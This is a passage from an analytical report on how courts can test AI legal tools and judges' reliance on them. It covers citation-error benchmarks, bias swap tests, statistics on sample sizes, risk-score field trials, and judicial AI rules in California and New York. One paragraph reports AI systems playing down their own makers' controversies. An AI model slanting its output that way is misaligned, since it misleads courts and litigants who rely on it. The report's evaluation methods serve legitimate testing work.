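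Software that checks citations needs testing as well. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from old appeal briefs, added some misstatements that AI had produced, and tested whether AI agents with search tools could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, including most of the misquotations and misstated holdings but only about half of the wrong page numbers. Nearly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. An agent running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms (about a quarter of its flags) but missed 37 per cent of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the material contained an error. The share should be much lower in a court's own drafts, so false alarms would make up more of the flags, and staff might start to ignore the flags altogether.

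### What a summary leaves out

To measure omissions, the tester needs a list of what the summary should contain. Two lawyers can each read a closed file and write down the arguments and facts that could affect the outcome, then settle their differences before anyone runs the tool. Markers then count the listed items missing from the summary and the statements in it that have no basis in the file. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) uses a similar fact-by-fact approach to help people find omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony.

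Overall quality scores are less useful here. In a February 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, several products beat a group of lawyers at summarising documents, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel came top, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. A judge would also want to know whether a summary had left out a date or the main line of defence.

The tester should report omissions separately for each side, because an overall rate can hide bias. Suppose a tool drops 6 per cent of all material arguments. It might drop the same share of the prosecution's and the defence's arguments, in which case it is inaccurate but favours neither side. But it might instead drop 2 per cent of one side's arguments and 10 per cent of the other's, which favours the first side.

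### Swapping names, sides and politics

To test for bias, the tester makes two copies of a file that differ in one legally irrelevant detail and compares the tool's results. CEPEJ recommends such counterfactual tests. The tester first has to run the unchanged file several times, because a model can give different answers to the same file. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* reports that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found models often reached different results on the same facts and law. Changing the detail reveals bias only if the answers shift in a consistent direction, by more than they vary at random.

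Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran the largest test of this kind. They made 177,100 versions of the facts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changing details such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age or the level of the court. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendant. They left out cases where the detail was legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery trial. In the main analysis of 15 models, changing a detail altered the output for more than 15 per cent of the judgments on average.

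Some of that was random variation, so Hu and colleagues also looked for consistent shifts. They tested 96 details for each model. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five would look significant by chance alone, but 14 of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could explain. The biases tended to resemble those that earlier studies had found in human courts, with women treated more leniently and defendants with rural household registration more harshly. Newer models were no better. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason step by step, so the study is limited evidence about the best models of late 2026.

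The models whose sentences were closest to those of the real judges also showed more bias. A court that chose a tool because it agreed with past judgments might therefore pick the one that most closely reproduced the courts' past biases.

A tester can swap the order of the two sides as well as the names. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. They gave models the facts and competing arguments, asked who should win, and varied the order of the arguments to check whether position alone affected the outcome. These cases have no agreed right answer, but a side should not win because its argument comes first.

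A tool that never changes its answer would pass every swap test, so the tester also needs to change a detail that should affect the answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Only the first affected GPT-4o's decisions.

Political bias is harder to test, because a questionnaire about a model's opinions may not predict what it does with a case. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with how nine of them would have voted in 48 real referendums. Models that looked left-wing on the questionnaire did not reliably vote that way. For two model families, Mistral and Llama, changing the language of the question changed the answer in 42 to 50 per cent of the referendums, so a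 bilingual court should test a tool in both of its languages.

Court decisions seem a better test of political leaning than referendums, but the choice of cases can hide a leaning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to vote on 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democratic and by Republican presidents. But many of the cases were decided unanimously or nearly so, and in those a model would agree with both groups about equally often whatever its politics. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) used only 32 cases, all contentious. A court could go further and write pairs of test cases that differ only in the politics of the government involved. For example, one application could seek to block a left-wing government's law, and the other a right-wing government's law with the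 same legal defects.

The tool's own maker may also be a party to a case. According to *Corporate Loyalty*, some AI systems play down their creators' controversies more than those of other companies. To check for this, a tester can put the supplier's name on one copy of a file and a competitor's on the other, then compare the results. The University of Zurich suggests checking AI evaluations in a similar way, by asking the question once with the source named and once without.

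In most of these studies the model decided the case or voted on it, which few courts would let a tool do. The swaps work just as well for testing tools that do research or write summaries. The tester checks whether changing the names changes which precedents the tool lists first or how much space it gives each side.

### How many trials a court needs

A low error rate can still spoil many decisions. If one citation in 500 is false, the chance that all 20 citations in a draft are sound is (499/500)²⁰, or 96.1 per cent, so about 3.9 per cent of such drafts, or one in 25, will contain at least one false citation. At the rate of 6.57 per cent that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, 74 per cent of drafts would contain one.

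A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With no errors in 300 trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 trials without an error.

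| Error rate to rule out | Drafts of 20 citations with at least one false, at that rate | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18.2% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 500 | 3.9% | about 1,500 | about 2,370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

These figures assume the trials are independent. Seventy-five drafts with 20 citations each contain 1,500 citations, but a tester learns less from them than from 1,500 separate questions, because one bad search can cause errors in several citations in the same draft.

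A court should set the pass mark before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to set it at a level its preferred product has met. Requiring 1,500 trials without an error would usually reject good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, half what the court allows, would make at least one error in 1,500 trials about 78 per cent of the time. Running more trials and allowing a few errors is fairer. Software can do most of the checking that 1,500 cases exist, but reading them to see whether they support the point they are cited for would take 250 hours at ten minutes each. A court might reasonably set a strict limit for invented cases and accept a less certain estimate for misstated ones, provided it publishes both.

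The pass mark also has to balance false answers against unhelpful ones. Demir scores a system by multiplying its wrong citations by a weight k and adding the number of questions it needlessly sent to a person. Lower scores are better. Suppose one tool makes 10 wrong citations and 50 needless referrals, and another makes 20 and 10. If k is 1, the second tool is better, with a score of 30 against 60. If k is 5, the first is better, with 100 against 110. Demir knows of no research that establishes the right value of k for legal work. In a court, the judges should decide how much worse a false citation is than a needless referral.

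### Results for legal research products

The best-known test of commercial products, run by Magesh and colleagues between March and May 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It covered products that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the products got wrong. The set included ordinary research questions, questions about recent changes in the law and questions based on a false premise. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each answered more than one question in six falsely or with a citation that did not support the answer. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for about a third. Its answers were also the longest, which left more room for errors.

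The results from 2025 look better, although the products and questions were different. That July, Vals AI put 200 questions from US law firms to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer blind. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 and presentation for 10. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that the AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and that lawyers working without generative AI scored 69. Vals AI acknowledges that these lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost marks for leaving out points on the firms' answer sheets.

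ChatGPT matched the specialised products on accuracy, at 80 per cent, but scored about six points lower than they did on sources. All but one of the participants, the lawyers included, did markedly worse when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. A test like this is far too small to verify an error rate as low as 1 in 500. Even a perfect score on 200 questions would not rule out an error rate of 1.5 per cent.

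Afane and colleagues were much more critical in 2026 of the commercial tools marketed as able to compare the law of all 50 states. Westlaw's tool answered 58 per cent of their questions correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64 per cent, while answering yes every time would have scored 50 per cent. STARA, a research tool that members of the team had helped to build, scored 83 per cent, or 92 per cent after they corrected the answer key. The team checked all of STARA's apparent false positives but only a sample of its competitors', so the 92 per cent is not comparable with the commercial scores. The sample suggests that full checking would have raised Westlaw's score only slightly, since only 5 of 47 apparent errors turned out to be correct.

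Test results also go out of date. LexisNexis withdrew from Vals AI's February 2025 comparison, saying that a product upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That is a fair objection, and it applies equally to a court relying on last year's test result. An upgrade can also make a tool less accurate, as the rise in ChatGPT's false citations shows. A court therefore needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce each change of model, and it should rerun the test before judges receive the new version. If it reuses old questions, it should add some that the supplier has never seen, since a company can tune a product to questions it has seen. CEPEJ wants courts to be able to return to an earlier system or change supplier, and a court would need one of those options if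 the new version failed the test.

### Who should run the tests

Suppliers can test their tools most cheaply, and before every update, but they also have the strongest reason to choose easy questions and withhold bad results. Vals AI tests a product only with the company's consent and lets the company withdraw before publication. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in its legal research test, and vLex withdrew before the results appeared, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise tools. The published scores therefore leave out the three largest research platforms. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. The EU puts legal duties on the makers of some court tools, but a court still needs results for its own law and tasks.

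Universities can publish unwelcome results if they can get access to the tool. When Magesh and colleagues ran their test, Thomson Reuters had not made Westlaw's AI research product generally available for education and research. A court can secure access by writing a right to independent testing into the purchase contract. CEPEJ likewise recommends independent technical audits and continued access to check algorithms and training data. Academics can also have a stake in the results, as the STARA comparison shows, so a court should ask whether the testers built one of the products.

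Courts know the tasks a tool would perform, hold the closed case files needed to test it, and employ the people best able to judge whether an argument it omitted was material. They seldom employ anyone who can design the statistical part of the test. A ministry of justice may have the staff and money to do this, but the government is often a party to court cases. If the ministry set the pass mark, it could reject a tool that is good at finding arguments against the state and justify the rejection on technical grounds.

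Whoever runs the test may also recommend the default settings, and most users never change a default. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI the same 24 questions once for all the states together and once for three states at a time. With the smaller groups, twelve answers changed and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 per cent. In a court, the defaults might decide whether older precedents appear at all and whether the tool suggests an outcome. CEPEJ's guidelines recommend that judges be able to opt out of AI suggestions, but also that judges not have to activate the system themselves, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. A tester should run the questions under each setting that judges could plausibly have, and the court should publish the defaults and let judges change them.

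The safest arrangement is for judges to define the task and set the pass mark, an outside laboratory to run the questions and publish the results, the supplier to fix the faults without seeing the next set of questions, and the ministry to pay. The laboratory still gains some influence if judges may use only tools that pass, as could happen where they are limited to an approved list, as in New York. It could then keep a tool out of every courtroom through its choice of questions, so judges need to be able to see the questions afterwards and challenge them.

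Testing can do harm once it moves into live cases. For the second phase of adoption, CEPEJ recommends that courts compare work done with and without the tool, evaluate "decision bias" and analyse usage patterns. Comparing how long routine orders take would reveal little about any judge, but an evaluator would have to examine what individual judges did to look for bias in decisions or to see who used the tool and how.

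## Testing how judges decide when AI helps them

An accurate tool can still make a court's decisions worse. A judge may accept its few wrong answers and override some of its right ones, or stop reading the parts of the file that the tool left out. Researchers can test the usual assurance that judges check everything before signing by measuring whether wrong suggestions change their decisions. They should make no difference to a judge who checks everything.

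Public confidence is poor evidence that judges check an AI's recommendations, because a judge's presence reassures people even when little checking takes place. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 people assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. People generally see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by humans. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap even when the reviewer did very little, though not equally among all groups of participants.

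### Three outcomes to measure

A judge can err by accepting a wrong suggestion from an AI tool, such as a misstated precedent, or by rejecting a correct one. The tool can also change how judges decide cases in which neither outcome is plainly wrong.

Associated Press (2019) describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, that illustrates this last outcome. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. The court commissioner, an official who rules on bail, thought it "a close call". The commissioner decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", a computer-generated risk score, and released him without bail. Another commissioner could have demanded bail without making a legal error. But if a tool tips thousands of close calls the same way, its designers have in effect changed the court's policy.

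### Planting errors in invented cases

To find out how often judges accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones, researchers can have them decide the same invented cases with no suggestion, a correct one or a planted wrong one. Suppose 60 judges each decide 15 cases, five under each condition, and every case has two possible outcomes, one of them clearly right. No judge sees a case twice, and the researchers rotate the conditions so that each case comes up equally often under all three. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

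| What the judge received | Decisions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| A correct suggestion | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| A planted wrong suggestion | 300 | 195 | 65% |

When the tool's suggestion contained a planted error, the judges went wrong 35 per cent of the time. They got 10 per cent of the same cases wrong without any suggestion, so the faulty suggestions raised the error rate by 25 percentage points. If the judges had checked everything, the bottom row would also show about 90 per cent correct. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by three percentage points, and judges rejected 7 per cent of them.

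The same figures show how accurate a tool must be to help. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, judges using it will decide 93*a* + 65(1 − *a*) per cent of cases correctly. That is above 90 only if *a* exceeds 25/28, or about 89 per cent. A tool that is right 85 per cent of the time would reduce these judges' accuracy from 90 to 88.8 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the tool's own, so researchers should plant mistakes that the tool has made in testing. Half the suggestions in this example are wrong, and a judge who notices two or three errors will become suspicious. Planting fewer errors is more realistic but requires more judges or cases. Researchers should never plant errors in live cases, where one could lead to somebody losing their home or liberty.

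### Risk scores in Wisconsin and Virginia

The best field experiment on judges tested the Public Safety Assessment, Dane County's risk score. It uses age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime. An accompanying formula recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, meaning release on a signed promise to return to court.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain how the trial worked. Clerks calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The trial thus randomised cases instead of judges. In interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of the total, judges who could not see the recommendation agreed with it 70 per cent of the time, and judges who could see it agreed 75.5 per cent of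 the time. Their decisions were no more accurate, according to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

Measuring accuracy was difficult because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got round this by comparing error rates with and without the score. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the judge set no cash bail and the person offended, *b* the share in which the judge set cash bail, and *q* the unknown share of people who would offend without it. The share given cash bail unnecessarily is *b* − (*q* − *e*), and adding the other kind of error, *e*, gives a total error rate of 2*e* + *b* − *q*. Random allocation makes *q* the same, on average, in both groups, so *q* cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can therefore tell whether the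 score helped without knowing how often the judges were right.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show a clearer effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the score was available and 58 per cent when it was not. The lawyers on both sides could also see the score, so their arguments may account for part of this difference. The score did not change the rates of new crime or missed court dates, the time people spent in jail before their cases ended, or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the score was poor at identifying risk and that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. They conclude that the score did no harm, but being asked for up to $500 instead of being released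 on a signature could itself be a harm.

Virginia's sentencing rules created something close to an experiment. Non-violent offenders whose risk score fell below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with very similar ones just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative and seemed to use the scores less over time. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

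Many of the overrides were deliberate. Young defendants have high risk scores because young people reoffend more, but judges were lenient towards them, following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A study that counted every override as an error would penalise judges for applying that principle. Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores had most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which also found apparent discrimination against Black offenders.

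*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores, finds modest effects, frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. It argues that this should calm fears of automation bias. That conclusion is premature for drafting and summarising tools. A risk score is one number among many things the judge reads and hears, and the judge can easily ignore it. A summary can determine which facts reach the judge, and a judge who rejects a draft has to write another.

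### Experiments with language models

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant for reviewing requests for default judgment at the Los Angeles Superior Court. When people sued over a debt do not respond, the company that bought the debt can request a default judgment, and court staff check whether its papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this check. Each student reviewed 12 real cases against seven requirements, and a randomly chosen group also saw the AI's recommendations, with supporting quotations from the file.

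The assisted students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time per requirement. Three trained reviewers had already marked each case independently, so the researchers could study the assistant's mistakes. The assisted students caught most of these mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students had avoided and also rejected some good advice. On whether the sum requested matched the original complaint, the assistant was right 93 per cent of the time and the students using it were right 91 per cent of the time.

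Serious defects were rare, which limits the findings. In each group, only 11 of 204 reviews involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students with the assistant caught nine of these and students without it caught eight, a difference too small to support any conclusion. The assistant seemed more useful where the court should have reduced the sum awarded. Students with it caught 17 of 18 such cases, while those without it caught 11. Planting more defects would have given firmer answers.

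How a tool presents its answer may also matter. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that free-form explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, while explanations that help them check the evidence can reduce that trust. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages of a legal complaint cut the time taken by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries on their own saved no time and did not improve the work.

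In a much larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 serving Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to Pakistani judgments and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second group, of 180, received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The third, of 182, took the general course without the chatbot. Judges in the first group sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 in the second.

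Districts where more judges had both the chatbot and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of judges had both, the estimated increase was 6.3 per cent, or 1,848 cases a year. If those judges alone produced the increase, each must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases. That is a surprisingly large effect for judges who sent roughly one prompt for every five cases. They had sent a little over 200 prompts each after 40 weeks, and judges in the study decide about 115 cases a month. The court statistics cover whole districts and only one year after the rollout began, so they cannot show which judges became faster.

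The evidence on quality is weaker. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent, which could be chance, and reversals may take years to appear. The researchers also had an AI model compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the training. It chose the later one as better in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges given the chatbot and specific training, against 42 per cent in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample agreed 73 per cent of the time. The researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's advice, so nobody knows how often judges accepted bad advice. In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an opinion with little input from them.

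### Cases without an agreed right answer

In many cases judges can reasonably disagree, so researchers cannot mark a decision as wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* had 123 retired judges and three AI models sentence offenders in two fictional cases. Because there was no correct sentence to compare against, the researchers used the judges' average as their benchmark. This benchmark measures how closely a decision matches those of other judges, who may share a bias.

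It is easier to measure whether judges miss important material, because researchers do not need to know who should win, only what any careful judge would address. For example, they can put a letter that contradicts the main witness deep in a long file, then give some judges the file alone and others the file with an AI summary that omits the letter. They can then count how many decisions in each group address the letter.

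They can also measure how much judges differ on the same file. In the study with retired judges, the AI models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Consistency is usually good, since a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case, but judges who all copy the same draft will also agree, even if the draft is wrong. Reversals on appeal provide an outside check, but a slow and partial one, because many losing parties never appeal.

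Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges but not the model. Lawyers disagree about which approach is better. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their work, Posner and Saran argue that AI should support human judgment instead of replicating it. This support could still subtly change judges' decisions if judges who consult such a model begin to decide as it does. Researchers could test this by giving the model's draft to half of a group of judges and checking whether sympathy sways them less than the others.

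### Protecting the judges who take part

A planted-error test gives every participant a score, and a court president who saw those scores could use them in an appraisal. Some studies can avoid individual scores. Dane County randomised cases, so its researchers could compare decisions made with and without the risk score and did not need to rank the commissioners.

If a study needs individual answers, volunteers can decide invented cases under random codes. The researchers, not the court, should hold the results and destroy the list linking codes to names once they have matched the data. A court can promise not to ask for individual scores and not to hold it against anyone who refuses to take part, but that would not bind a conduct body or a litigant who demanded the records. The researchers should publish results only for large groups, because in a court with three judges, each could work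 out the combined score of the other two from the average.

Judges who volunteer may be unusually careful or unusually keen on technology, so their results may not hold for other judges. About half of Pakistan's trial judges enrolled, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Retired judges have no promotion at stake, but they may never have used AI tools at work.

The Pakistani judges gave informed consent and two ethics committees approved the trial, but the researchers had access to login times, internet addresses and full chat histories. These records reveal far more about judges than a study of invented cases would. The researchers also promised the most engaged 1 per cent of judges on the courses an invitation to a symposium in Zurich, which meant they had to rank the judges.

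Researchers can also grade judges without their consent. *Man and machine* describes a study that used case records to identify which judges did better than an algorithm's recommendations and which did worse. The study covered only 62 judges, so anyone publishing such results should take care not to make individuals recognisable.

### Whether simulations miss the pressure of work

People behave differently in an experiment, where there is no backlog and they know that somebody will check their answers. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each default judgment, while the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had not rejected any for failing the requirements in the study. The unaided students caught most defects of that kind. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge the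 difference and suggest that a shorter time limit might make the assistant more valuable, because people working alone would run out of time.

A shorter time limit could also make people accept more of the assistant's mistakes. Researchers can test this by randomising the time limit as well as the suggestion, giving some participants four minutes per case and others ten. Judges who miss planted errors in a simulation, with plenty of time and an observer, are unlikely to catch them on a busy afternoon. A good result under the same conditions is much weaker evidence of how judges would perform at work. A court could follow up with a field trial that randomises access to the tool in real cases, without planted errors, and compares decisions across the whole group.

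An experiment lasting a few hours also cannot show how judges behave after an AI tool has given them mostly correct answers for months. Virginia's judges relied less on risk scores over time, perhaps because they did not find the scores useful. Judges might come to trust a good drafting tool more. To find out, researchers would have to retest the same volunteers after several months of use.

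## The rules courts set for their own judges

Courts that publish rules on AI generally tell judges to check whatever a tool produces. The law students in the Los Angeles experiment still accepted some of an AI assistant's mistakes, even though they had little else to do but check its work. An instruction to check may therefore achieve little unless judges have to follow it and somebody notices when they don't.

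### Why judges write the rules

A minister who told judges how to prepare a judgment would be interfering with the work that judicial independence protects most strictly. Some ministers avoid even describing the courts' own rules. In December 2025 a UK parliamentarian asked the government what safeguards protected independence and accuracy when courts use AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025), Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, replied that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies and pointed to the judges' published guidance.

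Judges rarely write the rules alone. The task force behind the US federal guidance includes court executives and technology staff as well as judges, according to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025). This arrangement satisfies institutional independence but can still threaten decisional independence, since senior judges or administrators usually issue the rules to judges with cases to decide.

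### How binding the different documents are

A rule of court has legal force, and California has used one to require its courts to adopt AI policies. A practice direction, or practice note, governs how cases proceed, so it mainly concerns lawyers and litigants. In July 2026, Trinidad and Tobago's chief justice issued one on generative AI in court proceedings, and it took effect the next day, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary* (2026).

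Courts tend to be firmer with lawyers than with judges. *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Supreme Court of Victoria issued guidelines for judges and a practice note that mentions possible sanctions for lawyers who cite unverified AI output. In New York, a formal rule in force since June 2026 requires lawyers who use AI to review their court papers carefully, according to a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026). Judges and staff there are covered by a separate administrative policy.

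An administrative policy works much like an employer's computer policy. The court owns the devices, pays for the accounts and organises the training, so it can enforce parts of the policy by withholding access. Guidance is only advice, though a conduct body could treat widely accepted guidance as evidence of what a careful judge does. Guidance may come from outside the court system, as with *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of general, non-technical guidelines for US judges in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute.

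Ethics opinions are advisory, but they interpret a code of conduct that already binds judges. An advisory committee typically issues one in reply to a judge's question. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells judges who are unsure about a particular use of AI to ask the state's Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics.

The same policy applies older ethical duties to AI. It derives a ban on delegating decisions from two conduct rules, which require judges to promote public confidence in their integrity and impartiality and to dispose of cases "promptly, efficiently and fairly". Neither passage, as the policy quotes it, mentions software. The reasoning is that a judge who lets a program choose the outcome has not decided the case. A duty of competence also follows, because a judge who doesn't know a tool's common failures can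 hardly use it to decide fairly. New York makes this duty of competence a training requirement.

A judge who asks a chatbot who should win and copies the answer clearly breaks the ban on delegation. It is much harder to say whether a judge breaks it by reaching a provisional view, asking for a draft with reasons and finding the reasons persuasive. No conduct rule can specify how much agreement with a draft amounts to delegation, and only the judge knows how firm the provisional view was. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* notes that questions remain about how courts will enforce existing ethical duties when AI is involved.

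### California's two sets of rules

California treats judges' decisions separately from the rest of the courts' work. Its Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted a binding rule and an advisory standard on the same day in July 2025. Both appear in the council's *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (2025).

Rule 10.430 required every court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover court staff whatever they use AI for, and judges when they use it for "any task outside their adjudicative role". It must forbid users from entering confidential information into public AI systems or using AI to discriminate unlawfully. It must also require them to take reasonable steps to verify AI material, correct its errors and remove biased, offensive or harmful content. Courts may write stricter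 policies or ban generative AI entirely.

Standard 10.80 covers judges' adjudicative tasks. Its list is similar but uses "should" instead of "must". Judges should also verify AI material that other people prepare on their behalf. This clearly includes a clerk's memo and may include a proposed order from a party's lawyer, like the one a San Diego commissioner signed in the dispute over the dog Kyra, although it is not obvious that a lawyer drafting for a client is preparing material on the judge's behalf.

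The task force that drafted both texts considered a single rule for everything judges do with AI. It chose a standard for adjudicative work because this would identify the main risks and let judges decide how best to address them, according to *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's invitation for public comment on the draft.

That is a good reason to leave judges free to choose how they research a question or test an argument, but it doesn't justify making confidentiality optional, because forbidding a judge to paste a sealed medical report into a public chatbot doesn't influence how the judge decides the case. Under California's texts, a clerk who did this when booking a courtroom would break a binding policy, whereas a judge who did it when writing a judgment would only be ignoring a recommendation. Other confidentiality laws would still bind the judge,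 but then the standard adds little. Its advice not to use AI for unlawful discrimination also adds little, because the law already forbids such discrimination.

The council's draft required users to review AI material "for accuracy and completeness". The final version requires reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate and to correct erroneous or invented output. This wording may not cover omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the main line of defence but contains no false statements.

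Two other changes strengthened the rule. The draft defined generative AI as drawing only on the data used to train it, which could have excluded legal research products that search a live database. The final definition includes them. The draft also required a policy only from courts that permit AI, so a court that had never discussed the subject could have claimed to be exempt. Under the final rule, a court must either prohibit generative AI or adopt a policy.

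### Three tasks on either side of the line

Neither California text defines an adjudicative role. Whether a task falls within that role is obvious in some cases, but in others it depends on details the council left to the courts and, in practice, to each judge.

Scheduling hearings is mostly administration, so the court's binding policy applies when an AI tool finds a free courtroom and a date that suits both lawyers. But some scheduling decisions affect the parties' rights. A tool that ranks urgent applications might rank a tenant's request to stop an eviction so low that it is heard after the eviction date. Refusing to postpone a hearing can also decide a case, for instance if a key witness is in hospital. A judge would have good grounds for treating those choices as adjudicative even though they are labelled as scheduling in the software.

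When a California judge drafts an order with AI, normally only the advisory standard applies, because drafting the order is part of deciding the case. The rule covers court staff for "any purpose", so a law clerk who drafts the same order with AI must follow the court's policy. If the Mississippi clerk had used Perplexity in a California state court under the current texts, the clerk would have had a binding duty to verify the draft, while the judge would only have been advised to verify it.

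This has an odd consequence for decisional independence. A court's leadership cannot use the required policy to tell judges how to draft, but it can forbid their clerks to draft with AI, which would immediately affect any judge who depends on clerks. The task force's model policy also offers courts the option of requiring staff to give a supervisor or the IT department the username and password of any AI account they create for court work. If a clerk used such an account to research a pending case, anyone with the password might be able to read the judge's questions.

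Summarising briefs is the hardest of the three tasks to classify. It is better treated as adjudicative whenever the judge might rely on the summary instead of the brief, although a judge might regard it as preparation, like asking a clerk to put the papers in order. The UN Special Rapporteur's warning about summaries that play down evidence applies equally to arguments, and a judge who reads only the summary considers only the arguments included in it. If summarising is adjudicative, however, California has no binding rule, beyond existing law, on one of the riskiest uses.

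Classifying the summarising of briefs as administrative is no safer, because the court's policy can then dictate which tool judges use and on what settings. A presiding judge who wanted to ban the tools might not even need to argue about the classification, because the council's official comment says that courts may "entirely prohibit" generative AI and makes no exception for adjudicative work. California avoids binding judges to statewide rules on how they use AI in their decisions, but it apparently allows the leaders of a single court to deny them the tools.

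### Rules in New York, England and the US federal courts

New York's interim policy does not make California's distinction. Since October 2025, it has applied to all judges and staff, and to court work on any device. The policy came from a committee that the chief administrative judge formed in April 2024, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). Judges and employees with computer access must complete an initial course before using generative AI, and further training later. They may use only products on an approved list and must thoroughly review the output.

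The training requirement seems unusual. In June 2026 a consultant at the National Center for State Courts said the organisation knew of no state that had specifically mandated AI training for judges, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). New York's policy contradicts that, since it expressly requires judges to take the initial course. Completing a course is one of the few duties an administrator can check without learning anything about a judge's cases.

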